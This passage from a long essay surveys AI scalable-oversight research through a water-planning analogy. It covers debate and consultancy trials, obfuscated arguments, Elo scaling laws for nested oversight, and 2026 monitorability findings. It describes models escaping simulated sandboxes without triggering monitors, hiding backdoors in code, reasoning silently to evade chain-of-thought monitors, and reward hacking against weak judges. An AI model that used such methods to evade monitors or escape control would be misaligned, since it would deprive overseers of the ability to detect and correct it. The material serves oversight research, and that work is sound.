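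In another of his examples, which resembles the water project, a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. The product fails, and a worker who made one small component can't tell, even afterwards, whether his part was to blame. If a new water network built by a hundred contractors delivered too little pressure, finding the cause might itself be a large project.

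His readers replied that buyers can do well without finding the best refrigerator, and that a good reviewer sends back work he can't follow. The dangerous faults are then those in work he wrongly thinks he understands. Another reader observed that the maker of a thing can stay within what he understands, while its checker has to deal with whatever the maker did. The council can shift some of that burden by accepting only plans in a form that its engineers and the solver can test, even if this excludes some good ones.

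Christiano seems to be right about tap pressure and lead in the water, and Wentworth seems to be right about whether residents will be glad of the reservoir in forty years. On questions like the one about the reservoir, a weaker checker does nearly as badly as the three-case argument implies.

### A checker that can't turn a valve

A checker can be as capable as the planner without being as dangerous if it lacks goals of its own or the means to pursue them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper that introduced Scientist AI, separates intelligence from two other parts of agency, *affordances* (the actions open to a system) and *goal-directedness*, and argues that the worst dangers require all three. The guardrail it proposes would be at least as capable as the AI it guards, but would have no goals and could only give probabilities. If developers can build such a system,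 a council could have good reason to trust it more than an equally capable planner.

Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted AI, since the trusted one would be about as capable and probably cost about as much to run. One answer is that the city needs something to order pipe and direct crews, and a Scientist AI that did this would no longer be the system whose lack of goals made it trustworthy. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that sometimes carrying out an action may be the only way to find out how harmful it is. To learn whether a new treatment loosens lead from old pipes, the checker might have to try it in one district, which would require some freedom to act.

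The need for speed creates the same pressure. If a main bursts at night and the executor starts opening the wrong valves, a checker that can only report in the morning is of little use. The council may therefore let the checker stop the executor automatically. This is far less power than running the network, but it is enough to cut off a hospital, so the council would have to check how the checker uses that power.

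### Information without authority

A checker can be useful despite the three-case argument, because people can learn from a source they don't fully trust. Suppose one plan in ten has a serious fault, and an honest checker flags 80 percent of faulty plans and 10 percent of sound ones. A flag raises the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 47 percent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 2 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that the checker is protecting the planner and never flags anything, a flag still raises the chance of a fault to 47 percent, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to about 5 percent.

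If the disloyal checker instead tries to mislead the council by passing every faulty plan and flagging every sound one, a flag raises the chance that a plan is faulty to only 14 percent, and no flag lowers it to only 7 percent. The checker is still useful, but far less so. A council that didn't know which kind of disloyalty to expect couldn't calculate either figure, and would have to rely more on warnings that its engineers can test.

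The argument does show that having good information isn't the same as having authority over the result. A council can know that a plan has a 47 percent chance of a serious fault and still be unable to change it, because the contracts are signed or nobody else can run the network. The council could make the checker's warnings binding by agreeing in advance to drop any plan it flags. The planner would then have to produce plans that the checker accepts, so the checker's standards would partly determine where the water goes. If the council couldn't judge or overrule those standards, it would have given the checker part of its control over the outcome.

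## Can people judge between two advisers who both know more than they do?

To settle the dispute over the flow records, the council has to choose between two advisers who both know more than it does. Researchers study this problem by comparing debate, in which two AI systems argue before a less capable judge, with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues alone and the judge may question it before deciding. The comparison is a fairly direct test of whether a second adviser helps, because researchers can add or remove the opponent while keeping the judge and the advisers' ability the same.

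### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle. If the claim is true, a liar can expect to lose, and both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

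"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller follows this single line of argument instead of hearing every argument about every destination. Each opponent has reason to pick their strongest point, and she only has to judge between them at the end.

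The same method can make a huge calculation manageable. Suppose the planner says the river plan's 40,000 work orders will cost $900 million in total, and the checker disagrees. The planner then has to give a separate total for each half of the orders. If the overall figure is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, and the checker says which. The planner divides that half in the same way, and so on. After at most 16 divisions, they disagree about a single work order, which a councillor can compare with the supplier's quotation. She has done some addition and read one document instead of 40,000. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting the prime numbers below a very large limit.

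They also use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to describe the benefit of a second adviser. Suppose the judge can only do an amount of work that grows manageably with the size of the question. Alone, she can solve the problems in a class called P. If one adviser gives her solutions to check, she can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify but may be hard to find. If two advisers debate perfectly in front of her for enough rounds, she can handle PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

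In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. In their method, one side writes out a whole calculation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with *s* elementary steps, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion steps.

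These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never gets the final check wrong. The evidence must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. Likewise, if the planner could forge the supplier's quotation, the councillor's comparison would prove nothing.

### Flaws that nobody can find in time

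Because real AI systems have limited computing power, a dishonest one can defend a false claim with a thousand plausible steps, one of which contains an error that would take years of computing to find. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. The honest side may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, perhaps because measurements from a test well contradict it, but still can't say which step is wrong. If it picks a step at random, it has one chance in a thousand of picking the wrong one. If it picks any other, the judge finds that step sound and rules for the dishonest side.

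Later protocols try to protect an honest debater with limited time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes games in which the side with the correct answer can expect to do better even with a manageable amount of computation. Prover-estimator debate targets obfuscated arguments. One side breaks its claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to identify the false one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe its aim as reducing the risk from persuasive arguments that are hard to judge, which is a weaker goal than ruling them out.

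In much of this theory, the judge is an efficient program that uses only a few human judgments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which has the structure of consultancy and is the usual situation outside the laboratory. Its guarantees depend on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates have to be supplied for each use, and a council reading flow records would have trouble estimating either.

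### What the judge can follow

Suppose a debate comes down to one decisive step, which the judge can follow with probability *q*. If she follows it, she picks the right answer. If not, she guesses between the two. Her accuracy is then

*q* + (1 − *q*) / 2.

She is right 90 percent of the time at *q* = 0.8 and 60 percent of the time at *q* = 0.2, only ten points better than tossing a coin. The advisers' ability doesn't appear in the formula. Better advisers can help by finding a decisive step that is easier to follow, but if the answer depends on something the council can't understand, *q* stays low no matter how able the advisers are.

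A judge who can't follow the argument is unlikely to guess at random and may instead favor the side that sounds more confident or better informed. If she follows the argument and judges correctly with probability *q*, and otherwise relies on cues like these and is right with probability *g*, her accuracy is *q* + (1 − *q*) × *g*. If *q* is 0.2 and a dishonest side sounds convincing enough to lower *g* to 0.3, she would be right only 44 percent of the time.

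A judge with a single adviser can believe it whenever she can't tell whether it is right. If the adviser is right 85 percent of the time, *g* is 0.85, and the same judge is right 88 percent of the time, far more often than if she were guessing between two debaters. But all her remaining errors are cases where the adviser was wrong and she couldn't tell. If a misaligned planner is wrong mainly where it gains by misleading the council, those are the errors a checker should catch.

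### When the judge lacks information and when she lacks ability

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an encouraging early result for judges who lacked information. People answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI advisers could read, and a tool marked which of the advisers' quotations came from the text. People chose the right one of two answers 60 percent of the time with no help, 78 percent after consultancy and 88 percent after debate. Earlier readers with the full text had scored about 89 percent on similar questions.

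Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, using AI judges. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters, ranked by the Elo scores used in chess, made them more accurate. A lone adviser can argue just as skillfully for a wrong answer, but in a debate an equally skilled opponent can argue against it.

The judges in that experiment could understand the evidence once they saw it. Their position is similar to that of a council that hasn't read 40,000 work orders, but not to that of a council that can't follow a hydraulic model. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested gaps in both information and ability on nine tasks, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the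 wrong answer half the time. Debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone on tasks such as mathematics and science questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Kenton and colleagues then looked at cases where the adviser defended its own choice of answer, as a planner normally would. The adviser chose correctly on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task. With no opponent, it convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

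Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a judge. Their AI judges saw a programming or logic problem and a stronger model's answer, with or without a critic's opinion of the answer. In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic improved the judge's combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its criticisms as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Still, further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a council might get most of the benefit from one written critique and enough time to check it.

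Developers can also use debate to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on difficult mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's own accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers based the reward on the real answers. They had to limit the critic to 150 words because in early runs it won almost every time by writing at great length. A city that paid its checker for each successful objection might also find that the checker won by writing at length.

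### Judges with opinions of their own

A councillor will often have an opinion before she hears the arguments and will usually know which answer the planner prefers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested people who knew that an AI was right most of the time but not always. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The AI answered exactly three of the four correctly. After questioning it, people were right 71 percent of the time, less than the 75 percent they would have scored by accepting all its answers. Half of them had also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers, which didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy but did help when the AI was wrong.

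In the second study, 106 freelancers had much more time, about 20 minutes of online research for each of 48 questions. Some also received an AI-written list of points to investigate. Those with the list scored 73 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. The research made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including its wrong ones.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had earlier reported a more hopeful result in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that participants had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked. On factual questions, participants may have answered the ones they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that becomes less useful as models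 learn more.

Debate did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent in debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent in consultancies, where they heard from only one adviser. Debate seems to have helped largely by keeping judges who were already right from changing their minds. Judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a lone adviser argued for a wrong one. Those with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancies, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. Among sceptics, debate's lead over consultancy was less than five points and may have been due to chance.

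*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported results from 507 human judges. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since overtaken by newer ones, played both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among judges who read a debate. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could be chance. With roughly a hundred judges in each group, the nine-point difference between the final scores could also be chance, so the trial is clearer evidence that debate improves judges' accuracy than that debate works better than consultancy.

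In the formula, 57.6 percent corresponds to a *q* of about 0.15, and the 88 percent that Khan and colleagues found corresponds to 0.76. The comparison is rough, because people with false beliefs aren't guessing at random, and Khan and colleagues had trained and selected their judges. But it suggests that debate helps much more when people can rely on verified quotations than when they have only the arguments.

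Carro and colleagues got better results by combining judges. When they pooled the votes of small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Having the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. This would favour having a council vote as soon as its advisers finish. Replacing the councillors with weaker AI judges looks less promising, since debate made some models more accurate and others less accurate.

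Style can also sway people's judgement. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated AI debates about detective puzzles and rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon or length. Across 369 judges, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. It therefore changed *g*, the chance of being right for the wrong reasons, rather than helping anyone follow the case. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so their result shows that style can mislead people, but not how often it would in ordinary debates.

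Judges were also right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two and second in the other two, so part of the difference may come from the stories themselves. Judges who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. They may have been better at judging anyway, but a council could easily test whether asking its members to name the evidence behind each vote improves their decisions.

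### Advisers with opposed interests

Debate makes advisers compete by rewarding only the winner, while economists study advisers who already want different things. Suppose one company sells iron pipe, another sells plastic pipe, and both have the same test results. Each would like to leave out the tests its own pipe failed. If the council can verify any result it sees, each company gains by showing the results the other left out, so the council ends up with all of them. If the council can't verify results, both companies can invent them. Neither company has a reason to mention that half the old mains are still sound if both want to sell as much pipe as possible.

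In *Bayesian persuasion*, a standard model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, an informed sender commits to a rule for what it will reveal. The receiver knows the rule, uses it to interpret the message, and then acts. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) extends this model to a user who talks with several AI systems, none of which fully shares her goals. The paper examines when competition between the systems serves her as well as a single, perfectly aligned one would.

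Their condition is that some weighted mix of the advisers' goals must come close to the user's. Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the value to the user of taking action *x* when the state of the world is *y*, and let *U*<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *y*) be its value to adviser *i*. There must be weights *w*<sub>i</sub>, none of them negative, and a constant *c* such that, for every action and every state of the world,

| Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *U*<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*x*, *y*) | ≤ ε,

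where ε is a small permitted error. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every system wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its sponsor's drugs. A sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so the biases cancel out when the goals are averaged, even though no single system is well aligned.

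Suppose the city council values the leak-repair plan at 8 and the river plan at 6. One adviser values leak repair at 5 and the river plan at 9 because its maker would profit from the river works. Another values them at 11 and 3 because its maker would lose money from the river works. The average is 8 and 6, which matches the council's values. But if both makers would profit from the river works, one adviser might value the plans at 5 and 9 and the other at 7 and 8. Every weighted average then ranks the river plan higher, so the condition fails, and adding more advisers with the same bias won't help. Similar training could give advisers a shared bias even without a shared commercial interest.

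Collina and colleagues prove that if the condition holds, and a perfectly aligned adviser could have led the user to her best action, then she does about as well with the competing advisers as she would have with the aligned one. This is true in every *equilibrium*, a situation in which no adviser can gain by changing its rule while the others keep theirs. They also prove a similar guarantee for a user who tests all the advisers and then relies on the best one.

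Both results depend on the user doing something difficult. In the first, she has to know how each adviser decides what to say and draw the right conclusions from it. In the second, she has to measure how well each adviser would serve her. A council could do this for pump schedules by trying each adviser's schedule for a month and comparing the pressure and the electricity bills, but it can't for a reservoir, because it will build only one. In experiments, Collina and colleagues found that a mix of AI systems' values could match a target set of values, including people's answers to opinion surveys, better than any single system could. This supports their condition but doesn't test whether real people can get the benefit.

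### Applying the results to a water plan

The evidence for debate is strongest where a dispute ends in something the judge can check. The council's best cases are therefore disputes over a cost total that depends on one quotation, or over a claim about water pressure that engineers can test with a simulation. On such questions *q* can be high even if both advisers know far more than the council.

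All the human trials described here scored judges against answers the researchers already knew, so it is harder to say how far the results apply to long-range plans. Nobody yet knows, for example, how much silt a new reservoir will hold in thirty years. A debate could still expose an arithmetic error in the forecast or a drought missing from the flow records. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify, which might help the council identify the parts it can check. But the advisers may agree on the arithmetic and the records and still disagree about future rainfall, and the council then has no step it can check to settle the disagreement.

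Whether a lower tariff is worth flooding a popular valley has no answer key, because it depends on what people value. The same is true of the choice between Alaska and Bali, where the traveller only has to know which trip she prefers once she has the facts. If councillors can rank two accurately described plans, debate can help by correcting the descriptions. But if they are still working out what they want, as Ji argues people often are in large, irreversible decisions, debaters rewarded for winning have a reason to influence the councillors' preferences. An experiment that measures only accuracy wouldn't detect that influence.

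## How the chance of catching a bad plan changes with the capability gap

The debate trials mostly compared ways of arguing while the capability gap between the judge and the advisers stayed the same. But if a city starts with an equally capable planner and checker and then upgrades only the planner each year, the gap between them will grow. The council will want to know how fast the checker's chance of catching a bad plan falls as it does.

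This is a central question for scalable oversight, the effort to let weaker parties supervise stronger AI systems. Besides debate, its methods include *iterated amplification*, in which people split a hard task into parts that AI assistants can do, and developers then train a new system to match the combined result. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, developers train a strong model on a weaker model's judgments and hope that it learns the intended task rather than the weaker model's mistakes. Developers could also repeat such methods, using each trusted system to oversee a somewhat stronger one.

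In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often this would succeed. They noted that earlier guarantees for such chains were mostly qualitative, while US standards for nuclear reactors call for less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. They treated oversight as a game in which one player tries to get something past the other. In the city, the planner would try to get a bad plan accepted and the checker would try to stop it.

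### Ratings and odds

Engels and colleagues measure skill with Elo ratings. Each AI model gets two of them, one for overseeing and one for getting past an overseer, because a model can be good at hiding faults and poor at finding them. If the checker's rating as an overseer is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the planner's rating at getting past one is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the checker wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>) / 400</sup>).

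The checker's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. With equal ratings, it wins 50 percent of the time. It wins 24 percent of the time when it is 200 points behind, 9 percent at 400 points behind, and about 1 percent at 800. Each 400 points changes the odds by a factor of ten, so a checker 400 points ahead would win 91 percent of the time.

These are the chances of stopping a planner that is trying to get a bad plan through. The formula doesn't apply to an honest planner, and it leaves out how often the checker would object to a good plan.

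### How general ability becomes skill at a task

The ratings in the formula are for skill at one task. A city shopping for a checker is more likely to know how capable a system is in general. Engels and colleagues propose that skill depends on general ability in three stages. Below some level *g*₁, a system can't do the task at all, and small improvements make no difference, as with a toddler at chess. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, skill rises steadily. Above *g*₂ there is nothing left to gain. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are otherwise. In the rising stage,

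skill = (lowest skill) + α × (*g* − *g*₁),

where *g* is general ability and α is the number of points of skill gained for each point of general ability.

A planner's 400-point lead in general ability can greatly reduce the checker's chance of winning or have no effect on it. Suppose that for reviewing pipe networks, the rising stage runs from 1,000 to 1,400, α is 0.5, and the planner's skill at getting faults past the checker follows the same curve. A checker at 1,000 facing a planner at 1,400 is 200 points behind at the task and wins 24 percent of the time. A checker at 1,400 facing a planner at 1,800 is also 400 points behind in general ability, but it wins half the time because both have reached the top of the curve.

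Engels and colleagues tested the curve with a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. The researchers gave the rules to various language models, had each write a program to play, and set the programs against one another. The weaker models' programs were all about equally bad. Skill then rose with general ability and levelled off among models that had found the winning strategy. The curve fit the weaker models less closely.

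Engels and colleagues measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. A 400-point gap means voters should prefer the stronger model about ten times in eleven. The researchers admit the measure is imperfect, since people may vote for a pleasing answer over an intelligent one.

For some of the checker's work on the water plan, more intelligence probably stops helping after a certain point. Once a system can run the hydraulic solver correctly, being smarter won't change its answer about tap pressure. But more intelligence might keep helping it spot a subtly slanted forecast of river flow, at any level of capability within reach.

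### Four games of oversight

Engels and colleagues then had language models play four games that resemble oversight more closely.

*Mafia* is a party game in which one player is secretly the culprit and the others, here five villagers, try to identify the culprit and vote them out. General ability helped both sides, but it helped the villagers more. In *Debate*, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the systems it oversees. On three of the four question sets, more able judges did better, while the debaters' ability made little difference. On the fourth, neither side's ability mattered much.

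In *Backdoor Code*, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program for hidden behaviour. This is the closest of the four to reviewing an engineering plan, and it has the least encouraging trend. The inspectors started with an advantage, and even the strongest attackers won barely more than half their games against the weakest inspectors. But the attackers' skill rose steeply with general ability, while the inspectors' skill rose only slightly. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their hidden faults worked. Inspectors were no more likely to miss a working fault when a stronger model had written it.

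If planners improve in the same way, a checker's detection rate could look steady for years while the danger grew. Suppose it always catches 80 percent of the harmful plans that would work. If an early planner produces one such plan in ten attempts and a later one produces nine, the share of attempts that cause harm rises from 2 percent to 18 percent. A council that tested its checker only on ready-made faults wouldn't notice the change.

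The last game, *Wargames*, is a role-play set in a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI system that wants to escape, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the results. After five rounds, the narrator decides whether the AI got out. More capable monitors did better, but more capable escapees did not. Engels and colleagues point out that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, so these results may reflect the models' storytelling more than their ability to get past a real monitor.

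They conclude that a good oversight task gives the overseer an initial advantage and is one where extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. A council has some influence over both. For example, accepting only plans that its solver can test would put the planner at a disadvantage without making the checker more intelligent.

### Chains of overseers

If the planner is too far ahead, the council could try to close the gap in stages. A small checker the council already trusts would vet a somewhat stronger system. If that system passed, it would vet a stronger one, and so on until one was strong enough to vet the planner. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Every stage has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each stage.

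Suppose a planner is 400 points ahead of the trusted checker in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. If the two skill curves coincide, so that equally able systems are evenly matched, a single stage succeeds 9 percent of the time. Splitting the gap into more stages lowers the overall chance of success. With two stages of 200 points, each stage succeeds 24 percent of the time, but both succeed only 6 percent of the time. With three stages, the overall chance falls to 3 percent.

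Now suppose the task gives the overseer a head start of 400 points, which cancels the planner's lead. With one stage, the overseer succeeds 50 percent of the time. With two stages, each overseer is 200 points behind the system it checks in general ability but 200 points ahead at the task, so it succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both overseers succeed 58 percent of the time. The overall success rate falls to 56 percent with three stages and 52 percent with four, because shorter steps make each stage safer but also add another stage that can fail.

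The gain is greater when the head start is larger. If the planner is 800 points ahead and the task favours the overseer by 800, one stage again has an even chance of success, but four or five stages succeed 88 percent of the time. In the most favourable cases Engels and colleagues calculated, a chain raised the chance of success from about 5 to about 95 percent. They proved that a single stage is best when the two curves coincide or when the task strongly favours the system being overseen.

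They also worked out the best number of stages for tasks that very strongly favour the overseer. Failure at any one stage is then rare, so the chance that the chain fails is roughly the number of stages, *n*, times the chance of failure at each. With a total gap of *D* points, this is proportional to

*n* × 10<sup>*D* / (400*n*)</sup>,

which is smallest when *n* is *D* × ln 10 / 400, or about 2.3 stages for every 400 points. A longer chain would add more risk than it removed.

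Wentworth pictured a hundred creatures, each trying to restrain a slightly larger one. He was right that adding levels can make failure more certain, but in this model it does so only when the overseer's head start is too small. His reader's small steps from policeman to slightly better policeman could work if policemen are much better at spotting bad recruits than bad recruits are at passing for good ones.

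Engels and colleagues applied the same calculation to their four games, using the trends they had measured and the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | Effect of general ability on the overseer's skill | Effect on the skill of the system overseen | Estimated success of the best chain across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises, and faster than its opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
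| Debate | Rises | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Almost none | 9.4% |

Oversight by debate across this gap would succeed 51.7 percent of the time, which is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin picks the right side half the time. Debate's score is far higher than those of the other games, but a player who acts at random in those games almost never wins. Wargames has much the same trends as Debate but the lowest score of all, presumably because its overseers start so far behind and can't win half the time by guessing.

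The percentages are projections, since nobody played out a full chain. Engels and colleagues extended the trends from single games, assuming that no system's skill would level off and that the stages are independent. In practice, an early error could easily make later ones more likely. The models were deceptive only because they were instructed to be, and a system that developed hidden goals during training might behave differently. Most of the games' rules also exclude cooperation between the two sides. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to systems of late 2026, though the way the results depend on the task is likely to hold for longer.

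Another assumption in the calculation is that winning a game makes the stronger system trustworthy, but catching a system in a deception doesn't by itself make that system fit to vet the next one.

### Many checkers watching one another

The council could use more checkers instead of better ones. *“Redundant” AI alignment*, an undated essay, models a group of AI systems in which any one may turn against people and the rest try to shut it down. It assumes that developers know how to align such systems with a given person's wishes, but that the alignment sometimes fails.

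If the systems can't combine their efforts, the only one that can get away with turning is the most capable, since nothing else can stop it. Adding systems then gives no protection, and does harm if more capable systems are more likely to turn. If they cooperate perfectly, their abilities add up, and a large group can stop almost any single member. The essay puts reality somewhere in between. When *M* systems work together, their effective strength is

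*a* × *M*<sup>−*c*</sup> × (the sum of their capabilities),

where *c* is the cost of working together and *a* is below one if escaping is easier than catching. The essay expects that it usually will be, because a system that means to escape can wait for a good moment.

Suppose every system has a capability of 10, *c* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.4. Four systems have a joint strength of 8, which isn't enough to stop a fifth, but nine have a joint strength of 12, which is enough to stop a tenth. If the system they need to stop has a capability of 20 instead, it takes more than 25 of them, and if it has a capability of 100, it takes more than 625.

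The number of checkers needed therefore depends on how much more capable the best system can become than the rest. The essay assumes that each improvement multiplies a system's capability, and that improvements arrive at random times. If every improvement adds 10 percent, a system whose number of improvements is one standard deviation above average will be about 1.35 times as capable as a typical one when systems average 10 improvements, and about 2.6 times when they average 100.

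In the simulations, each system has an average 5 percent chance of turning, but that chance and the other quantities are uncertain. Early on, while capabilities are close, the estimated chance of a catastrophe with ten systems was at most 15 percent in 95 percent of simulations. With 200 systems, it was 1 percent or less. After capabilities had spread out, the chance was still quite likely to be above 10 percent, even with 200 systems. The essay recommends redundancy for the early period and predicts that its value will fall, perhaps quickly.

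A city could keep its systems equally capable by running identical copies and upgrading them together. But in the model, each system turns or stays loyal independently of the others, and systems never help one another escape. The model's early results are therefore probably too optimistic for a city that buys 200 copies of one product.

### Monitoring in late 2026

People already commonly use one frontier AI agent to review another's actions and the reasoning text the second agent writes while planning them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The institute calls a system *monitorable* to the extent that people can tell what it is doing from this kind of evidence.

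*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts and predicted that many of the foundations of such monitoring would erode without effective intervention. By December the institute had results from its own tests of new models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

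According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model previously tested could manage only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. A monitor that reads what a system writes learns less when the system can do more without writing.

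In another test, the institute told models to try to escape a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a system can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the least protected version, a pre-release copy of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. If the monitor was equally good throughout, that increase is equivalent to a gain of more than 260 Elo points relative to the monitor.

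That comparison needs some care because Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it succeeded in only about 16 percent of all runs. An attempt also counted as a success only if the model both got out and went unnoticed, so some of the gain may come from being better at getting out, as in Backdoor Code. The newest model tested, whose developer the institute didn't name, scored 32 percent, so newer models didn't always score higher. The monitor caught nearly every attempt where getting out took the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

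Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the trend to continue, with more intelligent models being harder to monitor through their written reasoning. They studied OpenAI's methods of building models and found that better initial training helped models to reason without writing, and that later training could give them more control over what they wrote. But developers may be able to counter the trend. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. It helped with all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The institute's findings describe what happens under current training, which developers can change.

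METR's review of a risk assessment by Anthropic suggests that monitoring isn't the main reason the danger has stayed low so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that misaligned models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, starting from the claim that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or to training that had made the models trustworthy, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions.

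In the Elo model's terms, the systems were safe because they were still near the flat start of the curve for getting past an overseer. People are protected without a checker while systems stay there, but this gives no evidence about how well a checker would do once systems reach the rising part. There are signs that this protection is shrinking. Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post on the assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR also judged the risk from AI that speeds up AI research to be low, but thought it plausible that models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

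### What equal ability buys

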